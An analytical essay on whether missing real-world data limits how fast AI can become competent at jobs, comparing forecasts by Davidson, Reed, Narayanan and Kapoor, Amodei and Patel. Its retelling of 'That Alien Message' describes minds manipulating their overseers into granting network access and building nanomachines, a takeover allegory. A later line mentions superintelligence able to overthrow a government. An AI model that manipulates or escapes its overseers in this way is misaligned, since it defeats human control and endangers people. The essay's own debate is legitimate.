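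Tom Davidson comes to nearly the opposite conclusion in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), but even he expects AI companies to start out without data on how to do most jobs. The dispute is about how easily an agent could get the data it lacks.

### What an agent can work out from little evidence

*That Alien Message* (2008), a short story by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, makes a bold case that reasoning can make up for scarce feedback. Its people live in a world much like ours but have an average IQ of 140. One day, stars begin to brighten or dim, one each second, and each change carries one bit. After about seven weeks, the 4.2 million bits received form a single picture, and the next picture comes ten years later.

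From the first two pictures, people work out that they are looking at objects in a five-dimensional world, and they propose laws for how those objects move. They have to make major revisions to the laws after seeing the third picture, but the fifth looks almost exactly as they expect. Much later, the senders, who live far more slowly, begin to talk to them. People study the senders' psychology, persuade them to give access to their computer network, and trick one of them into mixing chemicals that build tiny machines. This takes half a billion years of people's time, which is only three days for the senders.

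Yudkowsky uses the story to argue that we extract only a tiny part of the information in what we see. He claims that an ideal reasoner with a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third video frame of a falling apple.

A story can't show that any real system could do this. But Yudkowsky also states two limits that apply to every reasoner. One bit can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. And a reasoner can't learn anything about a quantity from an observation that is uncorrelated with it.

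Suppose that one of 1,024 equally likely rules describes how a shop's customers respond to prices. Singling it out takes

log2 1,024 = 10 bits

however able the reasoner. An agent that tests one rule at a time needs about 512 yes-or-no results on average. An agent that can find tests which split the remaining rules in half goes from 1,024 to 512, then 256, and reaches the answer after ten. Ability can therefore reduce 512 tests to 10, but reducing them further takes prior knowledge that makes some rules unlikely. If the results are noisy, even the ablest agent needs more than ten.

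Ten bits may seem easy to get, since a small webcam picture of 640 by 480 pixels takes up over 7 million. It is harder to get observations that bear on the question. Newton's theory and general relativity, for example, predict almost the same fall for an apple. Over one metre they differ by less than about a nanometre, far too little for a webcam to show. An ideal reasoner might think of general relativity by the third frame, which is all Yudkowsky claims, but it couldn't tell from the frames that the theory was right.

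Real programs have provided little evidence for even that much. The online discussion *Minds that make optimal use of small amounts of sensory data* concerns a program that discovered physical laws. One participant objects that the researchers had told the program to look for conservation laws, in a situation they had picked because such laws were useful there. A comment that appears to be Yudkowsky's agrees that the result doesn't support his claim.

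The apple example also suits his case because physical laws are simple and the same everywhere, so evidence from any place helps. Whether the regulars on one street will pay £5 for coffee depends on their incomes and habits and on what the café opposite charges. A photograph of the street would help the shopkeeper a little, but she couldn't work out the answer from a few equations.

### What a simulation leaves out

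An agent could try to practise in a simulation, as robots do. Reed doubts that this would work for most jobs, because a system that has never done a task can't tell whether its simulated practice is making it better at the real one. His title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. A system that improves itself against its own tests might end up good only at the tests.

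Narayanan and Kapoor describe a hospital tool that failed in much this way. The software company Epic built it to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. One of the signs it used was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. That sign worked well on old records but couldn't help warn a doctor who hadn't yet noticed anything. Real use exposed the mistake, though a developer who thought carefully about when a doctor would consult the tool could have caught it beforehand.

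Reed's deeper objection concerns facts that don't exist yet. It draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that the knowledge an economy depends on is scattered among its members, so no planner could gather it all. Reed adds that people reveal what they want only when they deal with one another. A shopper may have no settled view of what she would pay for a new kind of bread until she sees it beside the old one. In that case, even a perfect simulator would have no preference to copy. Reed gives the example of Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about 12 hours. He plans his strategy for weeks, but within five minutes of play it has almost no relation to what the other players are doing.

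This is a good reason to doubt detailed plans, but people's reactions are often partly predictable. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, reports a counterargument from the economist Erik Brynjolfsson that companies such as Walmart and Uber may now understand consumers better than any decentralised process could. These companies learned from an enormous number of sales, so the example doesn't show that anyone can understand customers without dealing with them. It does suggest that one company's past dealings could tell a newcomer a lot about customers it has never met. The newcomer would have the least information when selling a new product or dealing with people who have reasons to surprise it, like Reed's opponents.

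Some outcomes are impossible for any reasoner to predict. Amodei mentions chaotic systems, in which small errors grow exponentially. If the error in a forecast doubles every day, measurements a thousand times as accurate extend the forecast by only ten days.

Narayanan and Kapoor think that people are already close to such a limit in many fields. In 2025 they predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events, or at persuading others to act against their own interests. By July 2026, the best AI forecasters had matched superforecasters. This is consistent with the prediction, but the prediction will fail if AI forecasters improve much further. The evidence on persuasion fits the prediction less well, since Claude raised about three times as much for charity as professional canvassers did. Narayanan and Kapoor had already discounted such tests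 because people often donate willingly. Even so, the canvassers were clearly far from the limit of what a conversation could achieve.

### How long it takes to gather the facts

AlphaZero taught itself chess in hours, while self-driving cars took more than two decades. Narayanan and Kapoor see the same feedback loop in both cases: a better system can handle more realistic conditions, which provide better data for improving it further. AlphaZero could repeat this loop as fast as its computers allowed, because a program can simulate chess perfectly by following the rules. Developers of self-driving cars could expand road driving only gradually, because a mistake might kill someone.

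Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays wherever errors are costly and good simulations don't exist. They add that societies probably won't, and shouldn't, allow AI developers to scale up experiments on people quickly. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan concludes that learning from the internet is over and that AI now has to learn by doing.

The two decades are only a rough guide to how long a more capable agent would take. Engineers spent much of that time inventing the technology, as well as collecting miles. An agent that arrived with today's methods, or better ones, could skip the inventing.

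#### A thousand people for four months

Pooling can greatly speed up the collection of ordinary experience. Davidson imagines that, for each job, 1,000 people record their screens and wear cameras on their heads for four months. That gives

1,000 × 4/12 ≈ 333 years

of experience, or more than eight careers of 40 years. The recordings also cause no extra mistakes, because the people are doing jobs they already know. At 1,800 working hours a year, they come to about 600,000 hours per job, at least six times as much as the demonstrations that Physical Intelligence used for its robot model.

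Rare events could still be missing from the recordings. If a worker meets a certain kind of emergency once in 1,000 years of work on average, there is a 72% chance that it never happens in the 333 years recorded. Like the demonstrations used to train robots, the recordings would also show little about how to recover from a beginner's mistakes.

More recordings also can't shorten a long wait for feedback. If 1,000 shops raise the price of coffee and watch for four months, they gather 333 years of sales between them, but none of them learns what happens in the fifth month. If regulars take a year to drift away, all 1,000 shopkeepers have to wait a year to find out. Amodei gives a more extreme example: even if AI found within ten years a way to double the human lifespan, nobody could know by then that it had worked.

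Experiments that depend on one another are also hard to speed up. Suppose each trial takes three months and has two possible results, and the result determines which trial should come next. Ten trials in a row take two and a half years. An agent could finish in three months by running every trial that might be needed at the same time, but it would need 1,023 trials instead of ten. Replacing 20 trials in a row would take over a million. Running the trials at the same time is impossible if a later trial uses something that an earlier one produced, such as a new strain of mice.

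Pooling also helps less with facts about a single place. Data from a thousand other shops can't show how this shop's largest customer, the hotel, would respond to a price increase. Davidson expects an AI to learn skills specific to one role by watching the only person who has them, as an apprentice does, and he accepts that this would be slower.

Companies may also refuse to share their records. Davidson points out that AI firms now win business customers by promising never to train on their data, because the customers fear that rivals would benefit. He thinks companies could be persuaded if AI firms offered to pay more, or agreed that an AI trained on one company's data would work only for that company. But an AI that learns separately at each company loses much of the benefit of pooling data, and Narayanan and Kapoor give this as one reason to expect slow progress.

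Davidson's overall guess is that AI could learn to do most work in competitive industries within a year of a very rapid improvement in AI itself, which is extremely fast compared with earlier technologies. But a system that spends months learning each job from recordings isn't competent on arrival, so even this optimistic forecast is consistent with the opposing argument on this point.

#### Amodei's position between the two

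Amodei rejects the idea that a superior intelligence would transform the world in days, and also the idea that it would add very little. He imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", millions of AI systems that each surpass Nobel Prize winners in most fields. He asks how much, and how soon, additional intelligence would help with a given task when other things are in short supply, just as an air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots.

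Amodei lists five things that could hold such systems back: the speed of the outside world, missing data, inherent unpredictability, constraints from laws and customs, and the laws of physics. For instance, even a very intelligent researcher has to wait for cells to grow. Particle physicists have many theories but too little data to choose between them, and Amodei suspects greater intelligence would mainly help them build a bigger accelerator sooner.

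But Amodei also thinks people often blame slow experiments when the problem was a shortage of ideas. Biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. He estimates that the most important discoveries in biology could come at least ten times as fast with many more talented researchers, because most of these discoveries don't depend on one another.

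In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei argues that intelligence is severely limited at first but increasingly finds ways around the limits. For example, it might develop a test on cells in a dish that replaces a long animal experiment. A reply on LessWrong objects that even this view may be too cautious, since nobody can be confident that most of these limits have no way around them. However, as with the surrogate index, the cell test can only be checked against slow results that somebody has already waited for.

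### Could a better learner manage with much less?

Davidson's main argument is that a trained network behaves very differently in a new setting from the *learning algorithm* that produced it, which is the procedure that turns experience into skill. A network trained to play chess is no good at Go, but AlphaZero's learning algorithm mastered both games. Researchers developed the transformer for text, but it also works for images, sound and robot control. Humans can learn string theory with brains that evolved for hunting on the savanna. Patel makes a similar point about models that reason at length before answering. Developers first tested these models on school mathematics and simple coding problems, and the models now do many other kinds of work.

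Davidson therefore expects AI systems to work on AI research first. Inside a data centre, they would develop a learning algorithm that needs no more experience than a person does, and perhaps less, before turning to jobs in the wider economy. He thinks the new algorithm could come from better training methods, much stronger in-context learning, practice material the AI makes for itself, or an approach nobody has tried yet. People show that such efficiency is possible, though Davidson isn't sure that a network trained from scratch will ever learn as efficiently as they do.

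He divides shortages of data into three kinds, each of which a more efficient learner would affect differently:

- *Quantity* means more data like the data a company already has, such as further recordings of ordinary shopkeepers setting prices.
- *Quality* means better examples of the same skills, such as recordings of exceptionally good shopkeepers doing so.
- *Coverage* means examples of knowledge and skills that are missing altogether, such as how to negotiate with a wholesaler.

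A learner as efficient as a person would need far less data and could manage with messy examples, as apprentices do. But if it had no information about how wholesalers bargain, it would still have to get some. Davidson says so himself, and claims only that better learning would reduce the facts it needs to an amount it could gather in months.

#### Finding a learner that works outside

Reed doubts that AI researchers confined to a data centre could find such an algorithm. To tell whether one learning algorithm is better than another, they would need to test it on a varied set of real problems, which he notes evolution had. In an objection Patel discusses, Cindy Wu says that defining a good measure of progress is most of the work and requires data and realistic environments.

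Patel replies that good general measures already exist, such as how quickly a system masters a video game it has never seen, or whether a model trained only on text from before 1700 could discover general relativity. Davidson suggests developing an algorithm on some digital tasks and testing it on very different ones, such as World of Warcraft or a government's outdated computer systems. If the algorithm learns those quickly too, it will probably learn tasks in the physical world. AI companies can check this on a few real jobs, so they don't have to work in the isolation that Reed describes.

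This answers much of Reed's objection, but most of the digital tests give prompt, reliable results and let the algorithm start again after a failure. An algorithm that does well on all the tests could still be bad at learning from late or misleading results, or too bold where mistakes are irreversible. Humans on the savanna, by contrast, faced deceptive rivals, slow consequences and fatal errors, so the human example supports Davidson less than it seems to. AI companies could build these difficulties into their tests, but they would have to know which ones matter.

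Davidson also describes how AI systems doing research could become newcomers in their own field. Today's models understand the transformer partly because people have written millions of explanations of it and programs that use it. When an AI invents a new technique, no such material exists. If the AI still learns inefficiently, it may understand its own invention less well than the method it replaced. It could write examples for later models to study, but Davidson expects this to take time and computing power. He would still be surprised if shortages of data made the whole process take more than twice as long.

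Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that one algorithm will learn efficiently in every context. They observed in 2025 that in-context learning was already efficient but worked only for a limited set of tasks. That set has grown quickly since then, as the ARC-AGI-3 scores show. They also write in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that many limits on AI lie outside the systems themselves, so an AI can't remove them by improving its own design. Even a perfect learner would need ten bits of information to choose among 1,024 rules, and it would have to wait a year for that information if the result took a year to appear.

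### Forecasts from late 2026

Patel's recent writings show how much depends on better ways of learning. In a post for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), he wrote that he could hardly see how models would learn on the job within a few years. In *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he argued that if models couldn't soon do this, AI with general human abilities was not imminent. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026), he left open whether automated AI researchers could solve the problem of sample efficiency.

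In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) writes that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. By November he expected AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027. He was most impressed by progress in mathematics, where an AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. He argues that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics AI now excels at, because it consists largely of well-defined problems and a method that works is valuable even if nobody understands why.

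This is good evidence that AI could soon improve AI. But mathematics is an unusually easy field to learn in, because a checker can tell at once whether a proof is correct and a failed proof harms nobody. AI research has much of the same advantage, because researchers can measure how well a new model predicts text it hasn't seen. Success in these fields doesn't show that customers or patients would provide useful results any sooner. Patel's forecast extends to work with them only if the automated researchers first invent a better learner.

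In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind forecasts a longer timeline. He gives a 10 to 20% chance that an explosive improvement will produce AI better than any human expert by 2029, and his median date for full automation is 2040. For him, the question is whether AI researchers with fixed computing power and a roughly fixed supply of outside data could keep improving AI many times over, and he thinks the evidence so far is too weak to expect it. Even so, he expects that by 2027 AI will be able to beat any game sold on Steam and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed.

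Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, on the other side of that debate, puts the chance above 50%. He expects current weaknesses, such as the need for huge amounts of data, to disappear fairly quickly once AI research is fully automated. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano sees a one in three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow a government could exist within a year without a slowdown, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*.

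These are forecasts of capability, and none of them says how long such a system would need to become competent in a particular setting. Davidson's estimate of a year for most work comes closest. None of these authors needs to deny that a newcomer lacks important facts, so their conclusions turn on the other three premises:

| Author | Premise on which the conclusion turns | The author's position on it |
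|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Reasoning and simulation can't supply the facts | Rejects it, because a few observations contain far more information than people extract |
| Reed | Reasoning and simulation can't supply the facts | Accepts it, because the facts come from real work and real dealings |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Gathering the facts takes a long time | Accept it, because safety and the pace of organisations limit each round of learning |
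| Amodei | Gathering the facts takes a long time | Accepts it at first, but expects intelligence to find ways around many of the delays |
| Davidson | No better way of learning removes the need | Accepts that some need remains, but expects a better learner to meet it within months |
| Patel | No better way of learning removes the need | Expects automated researchers to develop far better learners by 2030 |
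| Erdil | No better way of learning removes the need | Doubts that fixed computing power and data will produce such learners so soon |
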